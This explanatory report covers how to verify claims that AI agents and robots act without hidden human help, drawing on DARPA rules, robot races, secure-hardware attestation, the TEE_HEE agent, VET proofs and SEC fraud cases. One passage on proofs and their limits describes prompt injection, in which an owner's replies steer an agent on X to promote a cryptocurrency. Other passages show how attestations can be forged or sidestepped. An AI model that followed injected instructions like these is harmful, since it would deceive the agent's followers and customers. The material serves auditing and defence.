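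Testing a system on the verifier's own hardware gives the strongest evidence, but a visit to the vendor can be a good screening test. In May 2005, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was choosing among 118 teams building driverless vehicles. Two officials spent two and a half hours with each team, at a place the team chose, and watched three runs on a standard course of about 200 metres. DARPA (2006) found that the scores correlated well with the vehicles' later performance. However, these teams knew that a stricter test would follow, so they had much less to gain from cheating than a start-up that expects an investor to pay after one visit.

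A verifier can test the live service through accounts the company can't recognise, which prevents the special treatment that Nate allegedly gave investors. Buying 299 items at $20 each through a shopping app would cost about $6,000 before refunds. The verifier can't see human interventions directly, but can reveal the accounts afterwards and ask for the logs of those orders. By then the company can no longer treat those orders differently, though it could still alter the logs.

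Running similar tasks both in a sealed room and through the live service is often worthwhile, because the two results help explain each other. If the software gets 85% of invoices right in the sealed room and the live service gets 99%, something outside the software is improving the results. That could be people or a supplier database that the sealed copy couldn't reach. If both score 98%, the company has little need for hidden workers. It might still employ some, because the sealed test shows what the software can do alone rather than what the company normally does.

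### How DARPA kept people out

DARPA's Grand Challenge was a desert race for driverless vehicles, held in 2004 with a $1 million prize and again in 2005 with a $2 million prize. DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules* for the 2004 race banned teams from sending their vehicles signals of any kind, including light and sound. Vehicles could receive only navigation signals, such as GPS, that were open to every team. All computing had to be on board. Teams had to remove any remote-control equipment before the start, and touching the vehicle during the race, even with a remotely controlled tool, meant disqualification. A vehicle could send data to its team only with DARPA's approval, and DARPA would not approve any system that also required a signal to the vehicle.

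The vehicles needed one radio link, an emergency stop that could also restart them. DARPA supplied this equipment and operated it during the race, so no team could use it to send instructions to its vehicle. Inspectors also compared each vehicle with the technical paper its team had submitted, and any vehicle that differed substantially was disqualified.

To keep the task unseen, DARPA gave teams the route only two hours before the start. In 2005 it also closed the surrounding area to them from 29 July, ten weeks before the race. But the 2004 ban on signals applied only while a vehicle was on the route, so a team could spend those two hours planning its path by hand, which would be preparation rather than intervention. A stricter verifier could load the route into the vehicle at the starting line.

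In 2004 the best of 15 vehicles covered about 7 of the 142 miles. The next year five vehicles completed the 132-mile course. The poor results in 2004 are some evidence that the rules worked, because a hidden driver would probably have got further than seven miles.

The DARPA Robotics Challenge finals in June 2015 limited human help but didn't ban it. Robots had to do the work of a disaster crew, such as turning a valve and cutting through a wall, while their operators sat about a quarter of a mile away. IWL's *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals*, an account by the company that supplied the network equipment, explains how DARPA restricted communication between them. While a robot was "indoors", its video and 3D images got through only in one-second bursts, separated by blackouts of up to 30 seconds on a schedule that DARPA kept secret. The blackouts became shorter as the run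 went on and stopped after 45 minutes. A separate link for commands stayed open throughout but carried only 9,600 bits per second.

That is too slow for video but fast enough for a person to send decisions. IWL's example command, "move forward two inches", is 184 bits as plain text, which the link could send in about a fiftieth of a second. A robot that succeeded under these conditions had coped with sparse supervision, but a person could still have made every important choice. To show that a robot is autonomous, a verifier has to close slow channels as well as fast ones.

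IWL reports that the more successful robots tended to use the least data, and interprets this as a sign of greater autonomy. That is plausible, but teams with better data compression would also have used less. Some teams designed their software around the blackouts, for example by compressing complete images so that each could be sent in a third of a second and at least one would fit into each burst.

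DARPA was still refining its rules in 2026. In its Triage Challenge, drones and ground robots search for casualties and assess their injuries. The *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) clarify that misusing radios leads to disqualification. They also specify that any computers beyond the official base stations can't have controls that people could use during a run. This restriction is useful because an inspector watching the robots could easily overlook a spare laptop.

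### Remote control in China's robot races

The organisers of China's humanoid races have usually admitted remote-controlled robots and adjusted the scores instead. Beijing's first robot half-marathon, in April 2025, made no such adjustment. According to Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon to Be Held in Beijing E-Town*, either kind of control was acceptable, and rankings depended on the finishing time plus ten minutes for each replacement robot. Later events favoured autonomy:

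| Event | Treatment of remote control |
|---|---|
| World Humanoid Robot Games, August 2025 | Judges multiplied autonomous robots' times by 0.8 |
| Beijing half-marathon, April 2026 | Judges multiplied remote-controlled robots' times by 1.2 |
| World Humanoid Robot Games, August 2026 | Most races required autonomy; in workplace tasks, remote control halved the score |

The adjustment decided the 100-metre final in 2025. *Humanoid Robots Sprint in Beijing* (Yu, 2025) gives the autonomous winner's time as 21.50 seconds, against 22.08 for the faster of two remote-controlled rivals. But according to The Robot Report, the winner crossed the line third, so 21.50 seconds must be its adjusted time and its actual time about 26.9.

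A time penalty for remote control decided the 2026 Beijing half-marathon for humanoid robots. Michigan Public's *A humanoid robot sprints past the human half-marathon world record* (2026) reports that a remote-controlled robot made by the phone company Honor crossed the line first, in 48 minutes 19 seconds. *Humanoid robots shatter human record, showcase autonomy at Beijing half marathon* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the robot's operator followed in a golf cart. The penalty multiplied the robot's time by 1.2, to about 57:59, so the title went to another Honor robot, which had navigated by itself in 50:26.

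Even in the autonomous category, people could intervene with the robots in four defined situations, according to Li (2026), a Chinese technology reporter and not the Moltbook researcher. A verifier can't tell from the winning time alone whether anyone did, and would need the judges' record of interventions.

An adjustment of this kind reflects how much the organisers value autonomy, but it can't detect remote control. It also gives teams a reason to lie. If the remote-controlled robot's team had passed it off as autonomous, it would have won by about two minutes. Operators had to stay in their vehicles unless getting out was absolutely necessary, according to Beijing Municipal Government (2025). This rule makes operators easier to watch, but they can still send commands from a vehicle. A race that rewards autonomy needs checks on radio links as strict as those in DARPA's desert race.

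Summaries of the rules can also be too broad. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026) states that all track and other competitive events at the August 2026 games required full autonomy, except two hurdles races. But two weeks earlier, Beijing Daily's *机器人自由搏击高度还原真人规则* (2026) had reported that teams in the fighting event could use remote control, and that some robots would copy a person in a motion-capture suit. Anyone who saw a robot win at these games would have to check that event's rules before concluding that the robot had acted alone.

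### What robot demonstrations leave open

A company's own demonstration seldom comes with rules that an outsider can check. At an event in October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots danced, served drinks and talked to guests. Fortune (2025) notes that people were apparently controlling some of them, which Tesla had not advertised.

Guests at Tesla's Cybercab event learned mainly by asking that the Optimus robots had human help. When one guest asked a robot whether someone was controlling it, it replied, "Today, I am assisted by a human", as Entrepreneur's *‘Not Yet Fully Autonomous’* reports. Another guest, Robert Scoble, learned of the remote assistance by talking to an operator, according to TechSpot. The Star's *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024) cites an unnamed person familiar with the matter, who explained that Elon Musk had asked for the robots only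 about three weeks beforehand, which left too little time to prepare the software. Asking is easy and always worth trying, but a denial would have been much weaker evidence than these admissions.

A year later, Musk wrote that a video of Optimus practising martial arts showed "AI, not tele-operated" movement. This may well be true, but a video can't establish it, since an operator can stand out of shot. An observer would need to see the robot perform in a room that blocks radio signals, with no cable attached. The observer would also need to choose the movements on the spot, because a robot can replay a routine that a person recorded earlier.

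XPeng's demonstration in November 2025 addressed only whether a person was inside its robot. After an engineer cut open the leg, the robot walked off the stage, according to New Mobility News' *Xpeng cuts open Iron robot on stage* (2025). To rule out remote control too, XPeng could have let a reporter choose a route for the robot through a room shielded from radio signals.

The company 1X tells customers that people can operate its home robot, Neo, remotely, so this human assistance isn't hidden. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* explains that in "Expert Mode", people wearing virtual-reality headsets control the robot at times the owner schedules, and the owner can list the harder chores they should do. The Jerusalem Post reports that 1X's chief executive admitted people would do most of the work at first.

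Disclosure also makes Neo easier to test. Contrary Research's *1X* says deliveries to consumers have begun, so an owner could block the operators for two weeks, assign the usual chores and count how many the robot finishes. An owner who doesn't trust the setting could disconnect the robot from the internet, but this might also cut off software that runs on 1X's servers.

### How many tasks are enough

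A test without any interventions doesn't show that the intervention rate is zero. If people intervene in a share *p* of tasks, and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no interventions in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

If a system completes all *n* test tasks without human help, the 95% upper confidence bound on its intervention rate is roughly 3/*n*. Success on 20 out of 20 tasks is compatible with an intervention rate of up to 14% (the approximation gives 15%). Supporting a rate below 1% takes 299 tasks without human help, and supporting a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995.

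One intervention raises the bound considerably. The verifier then has to add the chance of exactly one intervention to the chance of none:

(1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = 0.05

| Interventions seen | Upper bound after 299 tasks | Tasks needed for a rate below 1% | Tasks needed for a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 | 6,294 |

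The verifier should choose a row before the test begins. Suppose a verifier plans 299 tasks but extends the test to 473 after seeing one intervention. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the chance of wrongly passing the system rises from 5% to about 7.6%, because the system gets two chances to pass.

A short test that allows no interventions can also fail honest companies. A system with a true intervention rate of 0.5% satisfies a claim of "below 1%", but it has a 78% chance of needing at least one intervention in 299 tasks. If the test instead had about 1,050 tasks and allowed five interventions, a system with a 1% rate would be just as unlikely to pass, but the honest company would pass 57% of the time. The company may therefore want to pay for a longer test.

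The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, which is often wrong. Suppose a verifier runs ten tasks on each of 30 days, and people help with either all of a day's tasks or none of them. The test then has 30 independent observations rather than 300, and a clean result gives an upper bound of 9.5% instead of 1%. Spreading the tasks over more days and hours reduces the problem.

People can't intervene in a sealed test, so the verifier counts failed tasks instead and uses the same formulas. This may overstate how much the system needs people, because the company's staff might also have missed some of the mistakes.

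### How a test can still mislead

A company that knows the test date can bring in extra staff or tune the software for it. To make this harder, a customer can agree on a three-month window and choose the day without notice. This helps most with live tests and visits, and less when the channels really are closed, because extra staff are then useless.

The company may also have a special test mode that might give the verifier a larger, slower model than customers get, or switch off human review for accounts it recognises. An inspector can compare the tested program with the one that serves customers. In principle, the inspector can do this from a distance through remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of what program is running.

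Even a large sample can miss human help if the test includes only easy tasks. Suppose 10% of a customer's invoices are handwritten and people type in all of those. A test of 2,995 printed invoices could show no interventions, though the true rate across all invoices is 10%. Random sampling avoids this, but a customer who cares most about handwritten invoices should test enough of them to calculate a separate bound.

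Answers prepared beforehand are harder to rule out, because a sealed computer can contain them. The Robotics Challenge included a surprise task that differed between the two days of the finals, so teams couldn't rehearse exactly what the robot had to do. A customer can similarly create new invoices with unfamiliar layouts and amounts.

Sealing a system can also remove a safety fallback that real use depends on. A driverless car that loses its remote assistance may stop in a traffic lane, which is dangerous and makes the car look worse than the service passengers use. The verifier can keep an emergency stop, as DARPA did in its 2005 race. Officials stopped a large truck called TerraMax at sunset, about 80 miles into the route, to protect the crew following it. They later let it continue, and it completed the course. A stop doesn't tell the vehicle where to go, but it can prevent a crash, so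 the log should record every stop and the reason for it. A stop that saves the vehicle from its own mistake counts as an intervention.

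## Proving who acted with logs, secure hardware and cryptography

A sealed test shows what a system can do on the day of the test, but a customer may want to know who handled a particular order on another day. Some developers therefore attach evidence to each piece of work, such as a log entry, a statement signed by a processor, or a mathematical proof. This evidence can establish which program ran and what it produced, but it is much harder to establish that no person influenced the result.

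### Logs under the company's control

Most systems keep a log, a file that records each action, its time and the account responsible. The company usually controls this file, so a dishonest company can delete the lines that show an operator's corrections, or have its operators work through an account named "agent".

A hash chain makes later edits to a log easier to detect. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of text, and changing a single letter changes the code completely. Each entry in the chain contains the hash of the entry before it, so if someone alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 501. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a system that records changes to a language model in this way.

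A company that holds the whole hash chain can alter entry 500 and then recalculate every later hash. To make such changes detectable, it can send the latest hash to the customer every evening. If it later rewrites that day's entries, the new chain won't produce the hash the customer already has. The company can still record a false entry in the first place. Otsuka and colleagues warn that such records are "only as trustworthy as the execution environments that generate them".

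Records from several independent parties are better evidence. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a system in which an agent can plan as it likes but can't take an action, such as issuing a prescription, until separate authorities have each supplied signed evidence that the conditions for it are met. A customer of the invoice-reading software described earlier could similarly compare the model provider's record of the model's output with the entry that reached the accounts. A mismatch would show that the entry was changed after the model wrote it, but the two records would still match if an operator had told the model what to write.

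### How secure hardware identifies a program

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Its makers intend to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering what is inside. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* explains that such an environment can hide a computation from the cloud company that runs the server, and can also produce a signed statement that it ran the customer's code. Producing and checking such a statement from a distance is called remote attestation.

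Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, set out the procedure, which has five main steps:

1. The developer publishes the program's source code.
2. When the secure hardware loads the program, it calculates a hash of it, called the measurement.
3. The program runs, then calculates a second hash from the input and the output.
4. The hardware signs a document containing both hashes with a key that the developer can't reach.
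5. The customer calculates both hashes independently, compares them with the document, and checks the signature against the public key of the hardware maker or cloud provider.

Jin and colleagues tested these checks by altering the program ten times, the signed document 100 times and the agent's response 100 times. The checks detected every change.

But the customer still has to know what the program does. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to the chipmaker AMD's version of the technology, cautions that "attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct". The attestation will still be valid even if the published code includes a screen where an operator can edit each reply. Few customers can read the code, but an auditor could do it once for all of them. The standard framework for remote attestation, summarised in *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), allows for this by separating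 the party that checks the evidence from the party that relies on the result.

### An AI agent that changed its own passwords

In 2024 Nous Research and the Teleport team at Flashbots, a cryptocurrency research group, used secure hardware to give an AI agent sole control of an account on X. They wanted to avoid the weakness of Truth Terminal, whose operator posted its output by hand. Many people had assumed that Truth Terminal acted independently. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), an interview study of people who build such agents, describes it as a chatbot that "independently manages" its account, and says supporters trusted it because they believed no human operator could manipulate it. Truth Terminal's fans launched a cryptocurrency that was briefly worth $1 billion.

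The new agent was called TEE_HEE. Its developers couldn't prove that they had forgotten a password, so they arranged never to know it. Nous Research describes how they gave the program the existing passwords for an email account and an X account, after which the program took over both:

1. It checked that the email account had no recovery options, then replaced the password with one it had generated inside the secure hardware.
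2. It did the same with the X password and linked the X account to the email address it now controlled.
3. It removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions, since the developers could have used any of these to get back in.
4. It obtained permission to post through X's software interface, and then posted every 30 minutes.

The hardware produced an attestation containing the account's name immediately after the password change. According to the published code, the program could request this attestation only after it had taken over the account. Anyone who trusted the code and the hardware could therefore conclude that the developers had locked themselves out.

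Followers still had to trust several outsiders. The agent's model ran elsewhere, and the program reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to AI models. If someone at OpenRouter had typed the replies, the agent would have posted them. Followers also had to trust Intel, which made the hardware, and trust X and the email provider not to let the developers back in. The announcement made the evidence harder to check than it should have been. It links to the source code and a measurement, but has "TODO" in place of the locations of the attestation and the packaged program.

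The lockout also lasted only seven days. The program then printed the passwords in a log that the developers could read, so that they could recover the account. From then on, the developers could have written the posts themselves, and the attestation would still have passed every check. A follower therefore had to check the date and read the part of the code that released the passwords.

### Proofs for agents that use other companies' models

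Many agents, like TEE_HEE, send their requests to a commercial model over the internet. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of proofs for such agents. The paper assumes that the company running the agent is dishonest and may swap the model, alter its inputs or invent its outputs.

VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) starts with an agent identity document, which lists the agent's model and tools, the internet address of each, and the method for checking its replies. The hash of this document is the agent's identity, so replacing the model or adding a tool creates a different agent. An execution trace then records every output, request to a tool and reply, with a proof for each step.

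VET uses a notarised web transcript to prove that a reply came from the model provider. Normal web encryption assures the company of this, but the company can't prove it to a customer, because it holds the encryption keys and could have forged the conversation. VET adds an independent computer, called a notary, which must set up the connection jointly with the company. The notary can't read the conversation, but it signs a code that would no longer match if the contents were changed. The company can then show a customer parts of the conversation and hide others, such as the password for its account with the model provider.

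If a company can hide the whole prompt from the verifier, an operator could write the answer in it and tell the model to repeat it. The verifier should therefore accept a hidden prompt only if the company fixed the text in advance and published its hash.

Notarising requests adds more delay as a conversation gets longer, because each request resends the whole conversation. Across the five models Grigor and colleagues tested, the first message took 1.2 to 1.8 times as long as a direct call, and the 32nd took 1.9 to 7.9 times as long. They report that a notarised request typically takes less than three times as long as a direct one, which is true of short conversations, but four of the five models exceeded that by the 32nd message. Summarising older messages would reduce the delay. The slowest 32nd message took about nine seconds, which is acceptable for an agent that makes a few important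 decisions a day. The researchers also built a demonstration trading agent whose decisions, with proofs, took 5.8 seconds on average.

VET lets a customer check whether an output came from the declared agent. Grigor and colleagues call their more ambitious goal "host-independent autonomy". It requires that every output be checkable and that the company running the agent be unable to influence its decisions significantly by covert means, such as delaying or suppressing messages. They say VET does not yet achieve this. Even if it did, the goal concerns only the company that runs the agent, while a claim of autonomy also has to cover people who work for the company's suppliers.

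### The person behind the search tool

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that answers tax questions. The agent's identity document lists a well-known commercial model and a "search tool" at an address that belongs to one of the company's contractors. A customer asks whether home office costs are deductible, and the agent sends the question to the search tool. A tax adviser reads it and types an answer, which the model rewrites in its usual style and sends to the customer.

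The customer then checks the proofs, and all of them are valid even though a person decided what the customer would read. The attestation confirms that the published program ran, and the hash of the identity document matches. One notarised transcript confirms that the model wrote the reply, and another that the paragraph came from the search tool's address.

VET can't detect this person because Grigor and colleagues assume that outside components behave as the identity document describes. They state this assumption openly and exclude collusion between the company and its suppliers. Their mathematical definition of a tool covers anything that takes in text and returns text, which includes a tax adviser typing replies.

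The drive-thru company Presto, whose human workers abroad entered customers' orders, could have passed the same checks. If it had listed the workers' server as an "order entry tool", VET could have authenticated every order.

The verifier could also demand an attestation from the search tool. It would then read the tool's code, find every address the tool contacts, and demand an attestation from each, continuing until every path ended in attested code or at a supplier it already trusted. Jin and colleagues also stop there, leaving the verifier to decide whether to trust outside services. A public price feed with thousands of other customers is a much safer choice than an obscure server.

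The execution trace can also help by showing which tools supplied the substance of the answer. Search engines normally return several links and extracts within a second or so. If a search tool takes forty seconds and returns a single paragraph that answers the question perfectly, the verifier should test it separately, for example by sending it 200 questions at once.

### Choosing the outputs and steering the inputs

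VET's guarantees cover only the outputs that the company delivers. Suppose a company runs 20 copies of a trading agent that guesses at random each day whether a share price will rise or fall. Over ten days, any one copy has a 5.5% chance of being right at least eight times, and there is a 68% chance that at least one of the 20 will be. The company can publish that copy's trades, with a valid proof for each, without disclosing the other 19 copies.

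Otsuka and colleagues point out that someone can run hundreds of copies of an agent under a single identity. Numbering the outputs would expose gaps in one copy's record but wouldn't reveal the other copies. The company could better guard against this by publicly naming one trading account before the first trade. TEE_HEE had a similar safeguard, because only one program held the password and it posted directly. The developers therefore couldn't choose among drafts, though they could have switched the machine off.

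A company could also present last month's proof as today's. To prevent this, Grigor and colleagues suggest adding a timestamp or a number from a public source of random numbers. Nobody can predict the number, so the agent can't have produced an output containing it before the source published it.

A person can also steer an agent through the messages it normally reads. For example, the owner of an agent on X could reply to it from a second account and tell it to praise a certain cryptocurrency. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions in text it should treat only as information. Otsuka and colleagues note that the agent's credentials remain valid throughout and every cryptographic check passes. A full trace would contain the message, but an auditor might not recognise it among thousands of others. Recognising it is especially difficult in customer service,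 where customers are supposed to give the agent instructions.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting behaviour as well as code. Its system, designed for agents on supercomputers, checks whether an agent's observed actions fit the job that someone authorised. Such a check could catch an invoice agent that starts copying files to an unknown server. It probably wouldn't catch an invoice agent whose owner had told it to approve a friend's invoices, because approving invoices is the agent's job.

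### What each kind of proof costs

Attestation and notarised transcripts have low enough overhead to use today. Zero-knowledge proofs and re-running the computation don't rely on special hardware or a notary, but they usually add much more overhead. The table gives Grigor and colleagues' rough estimates of the running time compared with no proof.

| Method | Running time | What it can exclude | What the verifier must trust |
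|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation of a program in secure hardware | 1 to 1.3 times | A different program, or an altered output | The hardware maker, and whoever can touch the machine |
| Notarised transcripts | 2 to 5 times | Forged replies from a model or tool | The notary, and the model or tool provider |
| Re-running by several parties | One full run for each party | An output that the declared program wouldn't produce | That most of the parties are honest |
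| Zero-knowledge proof | 100 to 10,000 times | An output that the declared program wouldn't produce | The mathematics and the software that applies it |

Secure hardware can cost more than the table suggests. Jin and colleagues' agent ran 34% slower on average. It also needed a computer with more memory, which raised the rental price from about 1 cent an hour to 19 cents, still a trivial amount for many businesses.

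In re-running, other parties repeat the computation and compare results. This works well for a program that always gives the same output for the same input. It works less well for language models, which often choose their words partly at random, and for programs that use live data such as share prices, which may have changed before the re-run. Repeating the computation only when someone disputes the result takes less computing. Re-running also requires giving the other parties the program and its inputs, which a company may not want to share.

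A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the underlying data. A company could use one to show that a certain model produced a certain answer without disclosing the model. But in Grigor and colleagues' comparison, a proof took about 15 seconds per output for a network with only 61,000 parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns. Modern language models have roughly a million times as many. For now, these proofs are practical mainly for small parts of an agent, such as a rule that limits the size of a trade.

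Repeating the computation or using a zero-knowledge proof instead would not expose the tax adviser. Anyone who repeats the computation has to give the model the same recorded search result, including the paragraph the adviser typed. A zero-knowledge proof would confirm that the model processed this paragraph correctly, without revealing who wrote it.

### Attacks on the hardware

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken the secure hardware that attestation depends on. SecurityWeek compares three attacks from that year, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, all requiring physical access to the server. TEE.fail worked against the latest Intel and AMD products and also undermined attestation for Nvidia's AI chips. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the cost of the equipment at about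 $1,000 and explains that the researchers extracted signing keys and used them to forge attestations. With a stolen key, a company could have people do the work and still present a valid attestation for its published program.

In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated an attack that used $159 of parts to disguise the researchers' program as a trusted one on Intel machines. The attack requires control of the server's software but only brief access to the machine (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026). The same month, XCA's *Mior* (2026) showed that attackers could forge AMD attestations using software alone.

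The chipmakers don't promise protection against physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) reaffirmed that such attacks are outside the scope of its product. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD took the same position and said it planned no fix. It added that there was no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail outside research. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way processors encrypt memory, which only new hardware can change. It also notes that machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack.

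This position makes sense for a bank that rents a server from a large cloud company, since strangers can't easily reach the machine. It is much less reassuring when the verifier suspects the machine's owner, who can open the case at any time. The verifier should therefore ask for the agent to run in a data centre that the suspected company can't enter.

However, an attestation doesn't necessarily show where the machine is. When the Ritual engineer wrote, Google didn't sign attestations from its Intel-based cloud machines, so they looked the same as those from a machine in somebody's basement. Amazon and Microsoft signed theirs. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports a related weakness, in which a customer checks a genuine server but an attacker diverts the connection to another machine.

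Running the same task with several independent operators can reduce the risk, because one honest operator is enough to expose a false result. This wouldn't suit an agent like TEE_HEE, whose independence depends on a secret password, because each extra machine that held the password would be another place someone could steal it from.

### What an attestation leaves out

Jin and colleagues studied attestation for the narrower purpose of proving that an agent's replies had passed through a guardrail, a program that screens for unsafe or false content. They warn developers not to advertise this as proof that the agent is safe. One guardrail they tested caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. A dishonest developer can also study the guardrail, which has to be public, and find harmful replies it lets through.

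Such an attestation is even weaker evidence of autonomy. To protect trade secrets, the developer keeps the agent private and loads it after the hardware has measured the guardrail and the code around it, so the measurement doesn't cover the agent. If the private part can fetch text from a person, the guardrail will screen that text and the attestation will still be valid. Jin and colleagues recommend limiting the private part to written instructions that can't run as code. This makes human help harder to hide, but a person could still send text through the outside services that the public code contacts.

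A company could truthfully advertise an "attested AI agent" even if the attestation covers only a filter on the agent's output. A customer should ask which files the measurement includes, what the code in those files allows the private part to do, and who runs each service the measured code contacts.

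## What regulators and courts require to show that a claim was false

A company can refuse to show its logs to a customer, but it generally has to hand them over when a regulator demands them. Besides proving that there were hidden workers, a regulator enforcing American securities law has to identify a specific statement and show that it was false or misleading and that it mattered to a reasonable investor. The regulator usually also has to prove something about the state of mind of whoever made the statement.

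### What counts as a false statement

Companies can often legally stay silent about how their products work. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't breach the ban on misleading statements in Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud. A company that sells "order processing" and never explains how it works could therefore employ typists to do it without breaching that ban. But if it says that 95% of orders need no intervention, it must also disclose any facts needed to keep that figure from being misleading.

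A statement can be misleading even if it is accurate as the company defines its terms. Presto's "non-intervention" rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff, and the SEC found it misleading because, without that qualification, investors would think people were hardly involved. The SEC could show how an analyst had understood the rate and that Presto's own executives had worried about the wording.

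A company can also mislead investors when it makes claims about a supplier's system without knowing enough about how it works. Presto's first drive-thru units ran on technology from a supplier, Hi Auto, and Presto claimed that these too eliminated human order taking. The SEC found that Presto had no adequate basis for this claim because it lacked a detailed understanding of how much human help Hi Auto's system needed. Presto had also published Hi Auto's completion rates without independently checking them. A company that buys "automated" processing therefore can't safely repeat the supplier's figures to investors without checking them.

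The false statement must also be material, meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly altered the total mix of information available. In the Presto case, the SEC cited the analyst, who would have considered the human involvement material in rating the shares. It also cited an investment bank that had basic questions about the supplier, and an asset manager who had warned Presto in December 2022 that investors needed to know the company had only one commercial deployment and no patented technology. Only the analyst's evidence directly concerns human workers. Still, it would be hard to argue that investors in an automation company don't care whether the product is automated.

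### How much the speaker had to know

To win under Rule 10b-5, the SEC must prove that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that negligence is enough under Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which covers obtaining money through misleading statements when selling securities. A founder who repeats an engineer's wrong figure without checking it might be negligent but not reckless. Under consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a deceptive advertisement without proving any state of mind.

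| Law | Who can use it | State of mind required | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 | The SEC and investors | Knowing or reckless | The SEC's case against Nate's founder |
| Section 17(a)(2) | The SEC | Negligence | Presto |
| Criminal securities and wire fraud | Federal prosecutors | Deliberate wrongdoing | The indictment of Nate's founder |
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | The FTC | None | DoNotPay, a legal chatbot |

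The SEC charged Presto under Section 17(a)(2), which doesn't require proof that anyone meant to deceive investors. While Presto's misleading statements were in circulation, a private share offering tied to its stock-market listing raised about $55.5 million, and another raised $9.5 million in May 2023. The SEC's evidence might have supported a more serious charge, since one executive had written that people processed all the orders. But companies often settle for a lesser charge, so the charge is weak evidence of what Presto's executives knew.

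The SEC (2025) alleges that Albert Saniger, Nate's founder, knew that contract workers were entering orders by hand, and charged him under Rule 10b-5 and all of Section 17(a). The employee's message telling him that the automation rate was "essentially zero" would be strong evidence that he knew, if a jury accepts it. The SEC has to show only that its account is more likely than not to be true, while prosecutors in the criminal case must prove theirs beyond a reasonable doubt, so Saniger could be acquitted and still lose the civil case.

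Investors who sue have a harder time than the SEC. Under a 1995 statute, their complaint has to set out facts that strongly suggest the defendants knew the claim was false or were reckless about whether it was true. They normally have to do this without the company's internal documents, which they can't demand until a judge has decided that the complaint is sufficient.

The suit against Innodata, a data company, shows how hard these requirements are to meet. In February 2024 a short seller, Wolfpack Research, called Innodata a "manual data-entry business driven by offshore labor", and the shares fell by more than 30% in a day. An investor sued, but in April 2026 a judge ruled that the investor hadn't adequately alleged intent or recklessness, according to Robbins Geller (2026), a law firm that represents investors. The complaint argued that the former chief financial officer's position would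 have made him aware that the statements about AI were false, which the judge called a "bare assertion". That part of the ruling doesn't settle whether people were doing the work, so it doesn't prove automation. Wolfpack's accusation also remains unproven, and the firm profits when Innodata's shares fall.

### Why Presto paid nothing

The SEC also charged Presto with lacking disclosure controls, the procedures a public company must have to make sure its filings are accurate. From September 2022 to December 2024, Presto had no established process for drafting, reviewing or approving its regular reports, and nobody was formally responsible for their accuracy. A regulator can bring this charge without proving what "non-intervention" meant. The charge would not have applied to Nate, a private company.

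The SEC imposed no penalty on Presto and ordered it only to stop violating the law, after considering its financial condition, its cooperation and the corrections it had made. The financial condition was probably decisive, since Nasdaq had suspended trading in Presto's shares five months earlier. A fine would also have reduced what was left for shareholders and creditors, some of whom had been misled.

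### Borrowed machines and a rolling truck

*The First Real Test*, a mid-2026 memorandum by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, compares these recent cases with earlier fraud cases in which a company's technology either didn't work or relied on undisclosed means.

Theranos, a blood-testing company, raised more than $700 million by claiming that its own analyser could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. According to the SEC, the analyser could run only a few tests, and the company processed most samples on modified commercially available machines. A patient could have received a correct result without knowing which machine produced it. In 2018 the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, settled with the SEC for a $500,000 penalty and a ten-year ban on running a public company, and in 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors. Presto similarly described Hi Auto's software as "our technology",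 though on a smaller scale.

The truck maker Nikola is a better comparison for staged demonstrations. It published a video of a prototype that seemed to be driving along a road but was rolling downhill. When a short seller exposed this in 2020, Nikola replied that it had described the truck only as "in motion". Like Presto's "non-intervention", the phrase was accurate, but most people would take it to mean something else. Nikola later paid $125 million to settle an SEC case that also covered many other statements. A jury convicted its founder, Trevor Milton, in 2022, but the president pardoned him in March 2025.

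### AI cases without hidden workers

AI washing, meaning false or exaggerated claims about AI, is a broader category than hidden human assistance. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $225,000 and $175,000 to settle SEC charges over AI capabilities they advertised but didn't have. Kubient, an advertising company, sold software that was supposed to detect fake views of advertisements, and told investors it had been tested on hundreds of millions of rows of data. The SEC alleged that Kubient had analysed no actual data. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

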